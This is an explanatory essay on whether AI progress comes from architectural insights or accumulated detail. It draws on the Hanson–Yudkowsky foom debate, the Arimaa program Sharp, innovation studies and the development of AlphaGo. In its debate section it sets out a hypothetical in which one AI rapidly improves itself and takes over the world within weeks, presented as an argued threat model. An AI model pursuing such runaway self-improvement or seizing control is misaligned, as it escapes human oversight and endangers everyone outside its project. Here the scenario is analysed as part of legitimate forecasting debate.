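# Architectural insight and accumulated engineering detail as sources of AI breakthroughs, and how one lab overtakes another

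## The question and the argument behind it

Researchers improve artificial intelligence (AI) systems in several ways at once: they think up new designs, refine old ones in thousands of small steps, give a system more knowledge of its subject, and run it on more or faster computers. People in the field have long disagreed about how much each contributes. The answer bears on whether a laboratory with a new idea can pass rivals who have spent years refining an old one, and on how far ahead it can then get.

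The standard example comes from the board game Go. In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without any human games. Earlier strong programs had relied on Go patterns written by hand or on records of expert games. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves, played only against itself, and became stronger than all of them. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it won 100 games to 0 against the earlier DeepMind program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol the year before. Its makers had given it little more than the rules of Go and the shape and symmetries of the board. The puzzle is how a program could become stronger by doing without the human knowledge that earlier programs relied on, and why no other group had built it first.

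AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. Training gradually changes those numbers so that the function's output comes closer to some target. Here the input is a board position, and the output is a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before playing a move, the program searches some way ahead through possible moves and replies, using the network to choose which lines to explore. The move selected by the search is usually better than the network's first guess, so training adjusts the network towards the search's results and towards the actual winners of the games. This makes the next round of searching stronger, and the cycle continued through 4.9 million games in the first three-day run. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as its own teacher. All this takes a great deal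 of compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system.

To compare systems, researchers need a benchmark, a fixed test that gives each system a score. In Go they can use the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of games. Silver and colleagues rated the final AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and its closest predecessor, AlphaGo Master, at 4,858. Under the standard Elo formula, that 327-point gap corresponds to about 87 wins in 100 games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 in their 100-game match.

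A system's architecture is its overall design, which includes its main parts, how they connect and how it learns. Its content is the knowledge it holds about a subject, whether written in by hand or learned from data. An architectural insight is an idea that changes the architecture and brings a large gain. The other proposed source of breakthroughs is accumulated detail, the many small refinements, settings, features and special cases that people add over years within one design. In Go, the hand-written patterns are accumulated detail, while the loop in which the network learns from its own searches is part of the architecture.

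### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The argument over how much architecture matters is older than AlphaGo. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated it in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. Their posts fill more than half of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local jump in an AI's capability, where "fast" meant weeks or hours and "local" meant within one system, which would leave everything around it far behind. Yudkowsky remarked that most people who rejected the idea rejected the speed. Hanson instead rejected the claim that the jump would be local. He could imagine AI as a whole improving very quickly, but doubted that one project would get far ahead of the others.

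Hanson approached the question as an economist. In November 2008 he imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its own tools to improve its tools, keeps the main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what could persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of success. A few days later he listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor in a race will exceed the second best. He wrote that the gap grows when quality depends more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones, and when winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks when competitors can learn about one another's work and copy the best of it. Yudkowsky objected to some of the wording but agreed with every factor and added several of his own, including how quickly a competitor can feed its output back into its next round of work.

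The two men largely agreed on what could give the best group a big lead over the next. They disagreed about how large each factor was, especially the one Hanson's list calls lumpy design. In the wider sense that matters for AI, lumpiness is the extent to which total progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones.

By 7 December Hanson was arguing that if developers share most of their standards and content, and AIs improve mainly by gathering more content, the whole sector might grow fast, but it is hard to see one project pulling far ahead. For that to happen, architecture would have to be powerful, and someone would have to find many architectural insights quickly. Twenty insights that each double a system's effectiveness would make it 2²⁰, or about a million, times as effective. Hanson thought even this was nowhere near enough for one AI to take over the world, and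 three days later he guessed that it would take about sixty doublings.

Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had the pattern of growth wrong. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. At the top of that range, the middle stage alone would be a millionfold improvement, about the same as the twenty doublings for which Hanson saw no evidence. The comparison is loose, because Hanson was counting something like total economic output and Yudkowsky did not say what his orders of magnitude measured. Still, it gives an idea of how much improvement the insights would have to produce in either version.

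Yudkowsky had meanwhile been asking himself a similar question: "How much of the AI problem compresses to large insights", and how much is unavoidable detail? On 11 December he answered that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and that architecture is mostly about deep insights. Hanson thought that AI researchers already spent too much effort on architecture, and that their systems had too little content.

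Hanson and Yudkowsky met again in 2011 to debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky defended the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, would quickly control a far larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had of theirs. Yudkowsky's support in the audience fell from 45 votes before the debate to 32 after it, while Hanson's fell from 40 to 33, leaving Hanson ahead by one vote. Hanson gave the result little weight because he thought contrarians usually win such debates.

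Hanson summarized the debate afterwards in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011). He wrote that the key issue is how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights are into the architecture of thinking in general, rather than thinking about a particular topic. For Yudkowsky to be right, many such insights must remain, and using any of them must require restructuring the mind that uses it. One team would find a powerful insight and build an AI around it. That AI would then search for further insights more efficiently than all the other teams combined, even though those teams share their results. It would find another, rebuild itself, and continue until it could start from almost no knowledge and within a few weeks know more than the rest of the world. Hanson set aside the general advantages of silicon and of code that a program can rewrite, because every competing team would have them.

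Hanson later restated Yudkowsky's claim even more starkly in *Foom Debate, Again*: within, say, a weekend, a cheap and unnoticed project in a basement becomes able to take over the world. A much smaller lead can still matter a great deal.

Yudkowsky revived the argument in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, where he took the program as "an element of evidence" for his side. As he remembered the earlier exchange, Hanson had expected architecture to matter much less than the knowledge that builds up in a field and the special-purpose components that many companies make for one another. A single laboratory should then find it hard to get far ahead, because it needs components from everyone else. But AlphaGo Zero was a simple program from a single laboratory, and it had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and improved. In two years, computer Go had gone from programs that came nowhere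 near beating a professional to programs far better than any human.

To the extent that nobody else could immediately build the same thing, Yudkowsky saw two possible reasons. Either Google had special chips, its Tensor Processing Units, that other groups generally could not get, or DeepMind had people who knew how to make existing ideas work and other groups did not, or perhaps both. These reasons concern hardware and skill rather than secret ideas, so a rival might overcome either one without an insight of its own.

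Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system, where a program can learn everything it needs by playing itself, and that AlphaGo was not a general AI. Hanson replied that finding one more simple and powerful tool was little evidence about systems that have to do most of the world's work.

Readers still argue about who won the debate. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review on the forum LessWrong, assesses the predictions both men made and concludes that Hanson probably did a little better. Commenters disputed the scoring. They disagreed even about what explained the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models (programs that learn to produce text). One side attributed it to a hundred small improvements, and the other mostly to much more compute, with a lot of engineering to make it usable. When people cannot agree on which theory the same two systems support, the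 question they are arguing about probably combines several separate questions.

### From one insight to a large lead

Neither man wrote the argument out in numbered steps. Reconstructed from Hanson's 2011 scenario, with the 2008 posts to fill the gaps, it needs five premises:

1. One architectural insight can outweigh years of rivals' detailed work.
2. More such insights remain, and they are not very rare.
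3. An insight can raise ability across many tasks.
4. Rivals cannot copy it quickly.
5. The advantage compounds, so that having one insight helps the group to reach the next.

If all five claims are true, a lab slightly luckier or cleverer than the others can end up far ahead in most kinds of work. But each claim can be true or false independently of the others, and people who argue about "insight" in general tend to switch from one to another.

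The claim that more insights remain leaves open how often they arrive. A single idea might wipe out a decade of refinement, but if such ideas turn up only twice a century, rivals would have decades to recover. The claim also combines two questions. Hanson had asked how often powerful insights occur and how many AI would need. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone is likely to find them in reasonable time and how large a group that takes. Someone could be sure that they exist and have no idea about the second question.

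In 2008, Yudkowsky defined "insight" as knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Applying this definition to architectural insights would assume that they are broad, which they may not be. A new design for a Go program could transform Go programs and be useless for anything else, so someone has to try it on other problems to show that it helps with them.

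The premise about copying concerns who benefits from an insight. If rivals can copy each new idea within weeks, then even powerful, frequent and broad insights will advance the whole field quickly without putting anyone far ahead. Hanson's fast-growing sector of AI developers is roughly like this, though its developers mostly share content. Yudkowsky did not find this reassuring. He pointed out that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not leave one another behind than that they will not together leave humans behind.

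Slow copying by itself gives a laboratory a head start but not a runaway lead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each insight doubles a system's effectiveness and that one laboratory finds a new insight every three months. Its rivals find none themselves but can copy each one after a copying lag of a year. The leader then settles at four insights that the others do not have, which makes its system 2⁴, or 16, times as effective as theirs. If the copying lag is one month instead, the leader never holds more than one uncopied insight, so its advantage never exceeds a factor of two. In both cases the lead stops growing. For it to keep growing, the pace has to change, and in the argument compounding changes it. If each insight brings the next one sooner while the copying lag stays at a year, the number of uncopied insights keeps growing.

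Overtaking requires much less than any of this. A laboratory passes its rivals as soon as it finds one idea that helps more than their accumulated detail on whatever task they are competing at. DeepMind's win at Go would have been just as complete if the method had been useless for everything else, if every other group had copied it within months, and if it had brought DeepMind no nearer to its next idea.

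## What separates an insight from engineering detail

We can only say that DeepMind's idea outweighed its rivals' accumulated detail if we can tell an idea from a detail, which is harder than it sounds. A program for the board game Arimaa is good practice because its programmer published how much playing strength several of his changes added.

Omar Syed, a computer engineer, invented Arimaa in 2002. He wanted a game that used an ordinary chess set and was enjoyable for people but difficult for computers. A player moves up to four steps per turn, which gives about 17,000 legal moves in an average position, compared with a few dozen in chess. Each year from 2004 to 2014, the best program, running on common desktop hardware, challenged three human players and lost. In 2015 a program called Sharp beat its three human opponents by seven games to two. *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, by Sharp's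 creator, David Wu, describes how the program works and what had changed.

### Five ways to improve one program

Sharp's architecture came from chess. The program looks ahead through moves and replies to a limited depth, uses alpha-beta search to skip lines that cannot affect its choice, and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who is ahead.

A component is a part with its own job that a programmer can improve or swap without changing the rest. For example, one component of Sharp's evaluation function scores whether pieces stand near the enemy pieces they beat most efficiently.

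Tuning means choosing better values for settings without changing what any part does. For example, Sharp ranks the available moves, then searches those below the top 10% one step less deeply and those below the top 20% two steps less deeply. Trying a first cutoff of 15% instead of 10% would be tuning.

Sharp's content includes a table that rates each square for the elephant, the strongest piece. Scale is the amount of compute, which for Sharp depends on the number of processor cores and the time per move. The contest's hardware rule left little room to increase scale.

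These categories overlap. The component that scores piece placement also contains content, since it encodes a rule human players had known for years. Whether something counts as architecture also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The search is a component of the whole program, but it has its own architecture for someone working on it.

Sharp had plenty of accumulated detail. Its evaluation function alone took thousands of lines of code, with dozens of tables and hundreds of numerical settings. Several thousand more lines only checked whether a player could win within the current turn. Wu first entered the contest in 2008 and refined the program for seven years, according to a profile by Harvard's engineering school. Even so, he told the school that one of his experiments in the last year had luckily led to a huge improvement.

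### Where Sharp's 400 points came from

Between the 2014 and 2015 contests Sharp gained about 400 Elo points in games against its own older versions. Wu gives separate figures for four changes:

| Change | Part of the program | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Generating tactical moves directly | Search | 80 |
| Placing pieces near those they beat (alignment) | Evaluation | Nearly 80 |
| Avoiding too many strong pieces in one area (imbalances) | Evaluation | About 35 |
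| Guarding against last-ditch attacks (swindles) | Evaluation | About 15 |

The four changes add up to about 210 of the 400 points, and the other 190 or so are not broken down. On the Elo scale, a gain of *d* points multiplies the odds of winning by 10^(*d*/400). The four changes therefore give odds of about 3.4 to 1 and the rest about 3 to 1, which multiply to the 10 to 1 implied by 400 points. This split is rough because gains measured in separate tests need not add up exactly. Games between versions of one program may also exaggerate progress. Sharp's rating on the Arimaa website, at two minutes per move, rose by 315 points over the same period.

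The half of the progress that has no separate figures did not necessarily come from small changes. Wu calls late move reduction one of the biggest improvements for 2015 but gives no separate number for it. With this technique, the program searches unpromising moves less deeply, then goes back to search a move properly if it turns out better than expected.

The 80 points for tactical moves raise the opposite problem. Alpha-beta search can skip far more positions when it tries good moves early. In 2011 Wu had trained a predictor on thousands of expert games, and it placed the expert's move in the top 1% of legal moves more than 80% of the time. But ranking the moves in one position took about a tenth of a second, far too slow for the huge number of positions in a search. By 2015 he had a faster method. He wrote code that produces promising moves directly, such as pulling an enemy piece towards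 a square where it can be captured. He repeatedly looked for positions where Sharp missed a critical move, wrote a generator for that kind of move, and adjusted it until it no longer produced too many candidates. The finished generators produce about 3% of the legal moves and capture about 97% of the difference in value between an expert's move and doing nothing.

This could be counted as one large advance or dozens of small ones. If Wu had listed every generator separately, the largest gain in the search would have been split into many minor ones. Any measurement of how much progress comes from large advances depends on this kind of grouping.

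### Three tests for an insight

Ablation, the routine machine-learning test of removing an idea and measuring how much strength the system loses, cannot separate ideas from labour in Sharp. Wu credits the search gains to innovations and the evaluation gains to "simple dedicated engineering", yet the best search change and the best evaluation change each added about 80 points.

Testing a technique's importance by removing it also gives credit to techniques that no longer give anyone an advantage. Sharp uses an old chess technique, the killer move heuristic, which tries a move early if it has worked well in a similar position. Wu estimates that this alone makes the search tens or hundreds of times faster, or more. Removing it would presumably weaken Sharp more than undoing any single change from 2015, but the heuristic gave Sharp no advantage over rivals that also used it.

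Ideas also interact, which makes it harder to measure what each one contributes. Sharp used to search one step at a time, so after trying a promising four-step move it had to go through every other move with the same beginning. In 2014 Wu put complete moves and single steps in the same list, where they competed to be searched first. This alone made a typical search about 20% faster. Together with the tactical moves, it also made late move reduction work well, which had barely worked in Arimaa before. If late move reduction needs both the shared list and the tactical moves, then a test that removes them one at a time counts the same gain twice.

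A second test is whether someone can state the idea in a page. This fits Yudkowsky's question about how much of AI "compresses" to insights. "Generate good moves directly instead of sorting all of them" takes one line, while the code that does it is long and full of special cases. But many minor ideas are short too. Sharp calculates the value of its pieces with a one-line formula that an anonymous user posted on a forum, with two constants given to ten digits. Wu finds the formula somewhat arbitrary, though its values agree closely with experts' judgement. "Use more processors" is even shorter. The length needed also depends on the reader, since a page that is enough for a specialist may leave out a textbook's worth of background.

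The third test, replacement, measures how much old work an idea makes unusable. This comes closest to what people found striking about AlphaGo Zero, which did without the hand-written patterns and expert games. By this test, Sharp's best year contained almost no insight, because Wu kept the chess-style search, the older evaluation terms and techniques that another developer, David Fotland, had pioneered about a decade earlier. But a good idea may work because it leaves everything else in place, and a team that rewrites its program in another programming language throws away all its old code and may gain nothing.

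One of Sharp's smaller gains shows how far depth of change and size of gain can come apart. The old evaluation function mostly added up separate scores, so a losing human could sacrifice several pieces to start an attack, and the program would happily take them. Wu changed the form of the calculation. He had the program estimate the probability *g* that Gold wins soon through an attack, the probability *s* that Silver does, and the probability *p* that Gold wins if the game goes on. Gold's overall chance is then

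*g* + *p*(1 − *g* − *s*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gold has no attack but is far enough ahead in pieces that *p* is 0.9, and that Silver's attack has a 0.3 chance of succeeding. Gold's chance of winning then falls from 0.9 to 0.63. This neat idea changes how the parts of the evaluation combine, and it was worth about 15 points.

### Changes to a design and changes to what people know

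Business scholars had a similar problem with the usual division of innovations into radical and incremental, which didn't explain why some companies lost their markets to changes that looked minor. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, explained this by distinguishing knowledge about components from knowledge about how the components fit together. For a maker of ceiling fans, a better motor is an incremental innovation, and central air conditioning is a radical one because it puts new components in a new arrangement. Henderson and Clark call a portable fan an architectural innovation because it has much the same blade, motor and controls as a ceiling fan, but they affect one another differently. They add that these distinctions are matters of degree.

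Their term is narrower than "architectural insight" because it covers only changes that leave the basic concept behind each component unchanged. It also does not require a large performance gain.

Their main evidence comes from machines that project circuit patterns through a mask onto silicon wafers. In early machines the mask touched the wafer, which could damage it. Later ones left a small gap. The components were nearly the same, but the mechanism that set the gap, which had hardly mattered before, now had to be very accurate. Its accuracy depended on how it fitted with everything else. Kasper Instruments, which supplied about half the market for the older type in 1973, added the gap as a routine extension with a slightly modified mechanism. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper mostly blamed errors elsewhere in the customers' production process. Canon brought out a properly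 redesigned machine, but a team at Kasper examined it and concluded that it was a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

Henderson and Clark found four changes of architecture in the industry they studied, and each time a new entrant took the lead. They acknowledge other causes, including manufacturing problems and rapid changes of management. The count cannot show how common the pattern is elsewhere, because they chose this industry partly for its several examples.

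Four years earlier, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson had classified major advances by their effect on what firms already know how to do. In their definitions, quoted in Rothaermel and Hill's *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (2005), a competence-destroying advance requires new skills, abilities and knowledge to develop and make the product, while a competence-enhancing advance builds on existing know-how. Tushman and Anderson expected competence-enhancing advances to favour established firms ("the rich are likely to get richer", as quoted in the Open University's *Knowledge and learning in the industry life cycle*) and competence-destroying advances to let newcomers in. Their results for airlines, cement and minicomputers supported this, although the airlines had no competence-destroying advance to examine, according to AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and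 organizational environments*.

Henderson and Clark classify a change by what happens to the product, while Tushman and Anderson classify it by what happens to people's skills, so new architectures don't always destroy competence and new components don't always enhance it. Henderson and Clark's example of a new component in an old architecture is the replacement of analogue telephones with digital ones, but specialists in analogue dialling presumably lost much of the value of their expertise. Kasper faced a new architecture, yet most of what it knew about lenses and light sources was still useful. Henderson and Clark wrote that an architectural innovation both enhances and destroys competence.

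Tushman and Anderson later helped to measure the difference in *A Structural Approach to Assessing Innovation* (Gatignon et al., 2002), which developed separate scales for whether an innovation is architectural and for how it affects existing competence. The correlations between the dimensions were generally small. The study also found that the term "competence-destroying" had combined two things, having to acquire new skills and losing the value of old ones. An AI researcher, for example, may have to learn a new method while everything they knew before stays useful.

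A firm may benefit from a technological change even if the change makes its research skills obsolete. Rothaermel and Hill give the example of drug companies after the arrival of biotechnology. The companies' laboratories lacked the new skills, but the start-ups that had them needed partners with specialized assets for bringing a drug to market. An AI laboratory with an outdated method likewise still has its computers and customers, which replacement tests limited to the old program will leave out.

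### Three hard cases

Residual connections are a small change to how the layers of a neural network are connected. Normally each layer passes on only its own output, *F*(*x*). With a residual connection it passes on *x* + *F*(*x*), its input plus its output, so the layer has to learn only what to change. Researchers introduced this in 2015 to make very deep networks easier to train. The change easily passes the brevity test. The result of a removal test depends on the network, since removing the connections may ruin a network with a hundred layers and hardly matter in one with five. In Henderson and Clark's terms, the change is close to a pure architectural innovation, because the layers stay and the links between them change. It is reasonable to call it an architectural insight, and one that enhances competence, since it makes almost no old work unusable.

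A better split of compute between model size and data is harder to classify. With a fixed budget, a laboratory can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. Changing the split is tuning by the definitions above, because it adds no components, leaves their connections unchanged, and uses the same total compute. Yet the rule for choosing the split fits in a sentence, the gain can be large, and the rule applies to many models, so it might also count as an insight in Yudkowsky's 2008 sense of knowledge that makes a wide range of problems easier. Some tuning probably helps more than most new architectures do, in which case a count of architectural insights alone would miss some of the large advances.

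The remaining case is a new combination of published parts, such as AlphaGo, whose main components other researchers had already described. Someone who examines the parts one at a time will find nothing new, much as Kasper's team found nothing new in Canon's machine. But if the parts connect in a way that nobody had tried, the combination is a change of architecture. Removal tests are particularly misleading here because, when every part is necessary, removing any one may eliminate nearly the whole gain. The contributions measured this way then add up to several times the total gain.

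### Is "insight" only a name for what worked?

A sceptic could object that people call an idea an insight only after it succeeds, and forget equally clever ideas that fail. If an idea must bring a large gain to count as an insight, then the claim that insights bring large gains is true by definition and doesn't help us decide where to look for the next one.

Late move reduction partly supports the objection. Chess programmers had used it successfully for years, but in Arimaa, Wu had previously got at most limited benefit from it and knew of no other developer who had reported success. Someone writing in 2013 could have listed it among the ideas that do not carry over to Arimaa. Two years later the same idea was one of Sharp's biggest improvements, because the program had become better at choosing which moves to search first.

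Separating the kind of change from the size of its gain answers part of the objection. Before they know how well a proposal performs, people can judge whether it changes a system's main parts, their connections or the way it learns, although Kasper's engineers show that they can judge this badly. Only a test can show how large the gain is. One can then ask what share of new architectures bring large gains without the definition settling the answer.

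Answering this question requires a record of the failures. Wu mentions three attempts to build Arimaa programs using other approaches. Two researchers tried Monte Carlo tree search, a method then common in Go programs, which judges moves by sampling many possible continuations. A third tried recognizing patterns and plans so that the program could examine as few as five moves in each position. None had significant success, and a chess-style program won the computer championship every year.

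## Computer Go: a new design displaces an old one

Monte Carlo tree search was invented in 2006 and caught up with the chess-style programs in Go within about a year, though it failed in Arimaa. Programmers then spent most of a decade adding Go knowledge to it. DeepMind's programs of 2015 to 2017 kept the search but made nearly all of that knowledge unnecessary.

A chess-style program needs an evaluation function, and nobody could write a good one for Go. In chess, counting the pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead. In Go, players place stones to surround territory, but the side with less territory often has the better long-term position. In *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues (2012) rated the best evaluation functions then known at beginner level. They also counted about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess, so a search that tries every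 move cannot look far ahead.

### Random games and Go patterns

A program can judge a position without an evaluation function by playing many random games from it to the end, called rollouts, and counting how many each side wins. Bernd Brügmann wrote the first Go program of this kind in 1993, but nobody took it seriously, according to Coulom's *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go*.

In 2006 Rémi Coulom, then a researcher in Lille, combined rollouts with a search tree in his program Crazy Stone. In outline, the program repeats four steps until its time runs out:

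1. It follows the most promising moves down the tree of positions it has already stored.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it finishes the game with a rollout.
3. It updates the win counts of every position it passed through.
4. It adds one new position to the tree.

Good moves collect more games, so the tree grows deepest where the play looks best. The program must still sometimes try moves that have done badly, because a few unlucky rollouts can hide a strong move. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a rule for this, also in 2006. Coulom, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, gives it as choosing the move with the highest value of

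*W*/*N* + *c*√(log *t* / *N*),

where *W* is the number of wins after that move, *N* the number of games that tried it, *t* the number of games for all moves together and *c* a constant. The first part is the move's win rate. The second is a bonus for moves that the program has rarely tried.

Crazy Stone won an online tournament on the small 9-by-9 board, but in longer tests on the same board it won only 25% to 36% of its games against GNU Go, a traditional program. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Coulom wrote that a single search over the whole position did not seem reasonable for the full 19-by-19 board.

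He soon changed his mind, and Go knowledge made the difference. In *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go*, Coulom collected 16,780 local shapes of stones from 652 games between strong players and added features such as whether a move captures something and how close it is to the previous move. His method treats each legal move as a team of features and the expert's choice as a win for one team over all the others. It then gives each feature a strength much like an Elo rating. The top-ranked move matched the expert's 34.9% of the time. Always playing that move made a "terribly weak Go player", but the ranking was very useful inside a search. Crazy Stone could begin with the few best-ranked moves and consider more as the number of rollouts grew, a technique Coulom called progressive widening.

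On the full board, Crazy Stone lost all 192 of its test games against GNU Go when it played without patterns, and all 192 when it used patterns only to make its rollouts more realistic. Adding progressive widening raised its win rate to 37.5%, and giving it four times as much time raised that to 57.1%. So the insight of 2006 needed a good deal of added detail before it worked well on the full board, which was the size people cared about.

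Go programs then gained more detailed knowledge. Crazy Stone learned its shapes automatically from human games, using kinds of feature that Coulom chose, while programmers wrote other rules by hand. The open-source program Pachi, for example, had rules for its rollouts about small patterns, threatening to capture stones and not leaving its own stones open to capture. In 2012, Gelly and colleagues reported that programs had gone from weak to strong amateur level on the full board. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, attributed most of the recent progress to more and better prior knowledge of this sort, and said it was widely seen as the main bottleneck. Progress then slowed, and according to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020), computer Go had been stuck around strong amateur level for years when AlphaGo appeared.

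### Several groups teach networks to predict moves

A convolutional neural network treats the board as a 19-by-19 image. Its first layer passes small filters across the board, and each later layer does the same to the previous layer's output, so the last layers can respond to arrangements that cover much of the board. Such networks had brought large gains in image recognition since 2012, and Go players also rely heavily on recognizing shapes.

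In December 2014 two groups independently reported using convolutional neural networks to predict experts' moves. Clark and Storkey (2014), at the University of Edinburgh, predicted 44.4% of moves correctly in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*. The best earlier result they knew of was 41%. Maddison and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google Brain and the University of Toronto, reached 55.2% with a deeper network of twelve layers. It beat GNU Go in 97% of games without looking ahead. Their smallest network, with three layers, won only 3% of games, so size accounted for much of the gain.

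A third group, at Facebook, built Darkforest and trained it to predict the next three moves rather than just one (Tian and Zhu, 2015, *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*). Its networks got 57.1% of next moves right, only about two points more than DeepMind's, but the gain in play was much larger. The best version, still without search, won 73% of its games against Pachi set to 100,000 rollouts per move, while DeepMind's 2014 network had won 11% at that setting.

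With tree search added, and 44 graphics processors (GPUs) to run the network, Darkforest reached 5 dan on the KGS Go server, a strong amateur rank. Little more than a year after the first deep predictors, this new program had matched Crazy Stone and Zen, the strongest commercial programs, which had been refined over a decade. It came third in a January 2016 tournament after a bug in its time management made it lose a game it was winning against Zen. Darkforest still relied on older engineering, though. Its rollouts used rules taken from Pachi, and it played worse when Tian and Zhu tried learned patterns instead.

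*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that AlphaGo's network predicted 57.0% of expert moves, against 44.4% for the best other research group, Clark and Storkey, when the paper was submitted. The 57.0% is DeepMind's most quoted figure about prediction, but it is less impressive than it looks because DeepMind had already reached 55.2%.

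Clark and Storkey also chose not to show their network the recent moves. Experts often reply close to the last move, so a network given the recent moves can predict the next one well without learning much about the game, and they wanted to know what theirs could learn from the stones alone. In AlphaGo's tests, showing a network how recently each stone had been played raised its accuracy from 47.6% to 54.7%. Its playing strength improved much less. Without search, its win rate against a reference network rose from 25% to 30%.

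The network AlphaGo used in matches correctly predicted 55.4% of human moves, almost the same as DeepMind's 2014 network. DeepMind reached the 57.0% figure by running a larger network on all eight rotations and reflections of the board and averaging the answers, which took 55 milliseconds per position instead of about five. With that delay in its search, AlphaGo won only 5% of games against its normal version. Its advantage over other programs must therefore have come mostly from something other than improvement since 2014 in predicting human moves.

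### AlphaGo learns to judge positions

Other groups lacked a network that could estimate who was winning. DeepMind built one in stages. First it trained a policy network, which gives a probability to each legal move, on about 30 million positions from human games. It then had a copy of that network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted the copy to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Finally, DeepMind trained a value network to predict who would win when the improved copy played itself.

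The obvious way to train AlphaGo's value network, on whole human games, had failed. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same winner, so the network memorized the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind fixed this by generating 30 million new games and training on a single position from each, which changed the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. People would usually call this kind of data preparation engineering, but without it AlphaGo would have had no usable value network.

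The two networks guide a Monte Carlo tree search. At each position in the tree, the program follows the move with the highest value of *Q* + *u*, where

*u* ∝ *P*/(1 + *N*).

Here *Q* is the average result of the search through that move so far, *P* is the probability from the policy network, and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried the move. Suppose, with invented numbers and a constant factor of one, that move A has *Q* = 0.55, *P* = 0.5 and nine visits, while move B has *Q* = 0.52, *P* = 0.2 and one visit. A scores 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60, and B scores 0.52 + 0.10 = 0.62, so the program tries B. If B's average stays the same, its score drops to about 0.59 and the program goes back to A. (In the full formula the bonus also grows with the square root of the total number of visits, so the program never gives up on a move completely.)

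In the 2006 rule, the bonus depends only on how often the program has tried a move, so the program has to try every move before it can neglect any. In AlphaGo's rule, a move to which the policy network assigns a very low probability gets almost no bonus from the start. Darkforest fell between the two, using its network to pick the top three to five moves but ignoring the network's probabilities when choosing among them. Tian and Zhu found that it sometimes missed a vital local move because the move was not on the shortlist.

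In 2016, human games were still useful for training. The policy network that imitated them worked better in this role than the copy that had learned from self-play, even though the copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this was because humans consider a varied range of good moves, while the copy concentrated on a single best one.

When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo judges it twice, once with the value network and once by playing a fast rollout to the end. It combines the two as

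*V* = (1 − *λ*)*v* + *λz*,

where *v* is the value network's estimate, *z* is the result of the rollout and *λ* is 0.5, an equal mix.

On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi, Fuego and GNU Go. It won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone even when it gave that program four free stones at the start. In October 2015 a larger version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in a formal match, though Fan Hui won two of their five faster informal games.

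DeepMind rated versions of AlphaGo with parts taken out, all on the same machine:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo with everything | 2,890 |
| No value network | 2,416 |
| No rollouts | 2,177 |
| No policy network | 2,077 |
| Neither network | 1,457 |
| Crazy Stone, for comparison | 1,929 |

Removal tests hardly double-count the gains from these two networks, though they can do so when parts depend on each other. The program loses 474 points without the value network, 813 without the policy network, and 1,433 without both, which is slightly more than the sum of the two separate losses.

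The row for neither network shows how far behind DeepMind was by the standards of the old design. With only rollouts and simple patterns, AlphaGo was 472 points weaker than Crazy Stone and won about 5% of their games. Its rollouts contained less hand-written knowledge than those of the best existing programs. It also lacked an opening book, progressive widening, and a popular shortcut that credits a move with the results of games in which someone played it later. Adding the two networks more than made up for this, which is direct evidence that a new design can outweigh accumulated detail.

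Hardware explains much less of the gap. The distributed version that played Fan Hui used 1,202 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 176 GPUs and rated 3,140. The single-machine version had 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs and rated 250 points lower. In a test at two seconds per move, AlphaGo with one GPU rated 2,181, about 250 points above Crazy Stone, though it had 48 CPUs to Crazy Stone's 32. Training, however, took a lot of equipment for a hobbyist or a small company, with 50 GPUs running for about three weeks on the first policy network and another week on the value network.

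### AlphaGo Zero learns from its own search

AlphaGo's search played much better than its networks did alone, but the first version did not use the search to train them. AlphaGo Zero uses its search to train a single network with two outputs, the move probabilities **p** and the value *v*. The network's only inputs are the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and whose turn it is.

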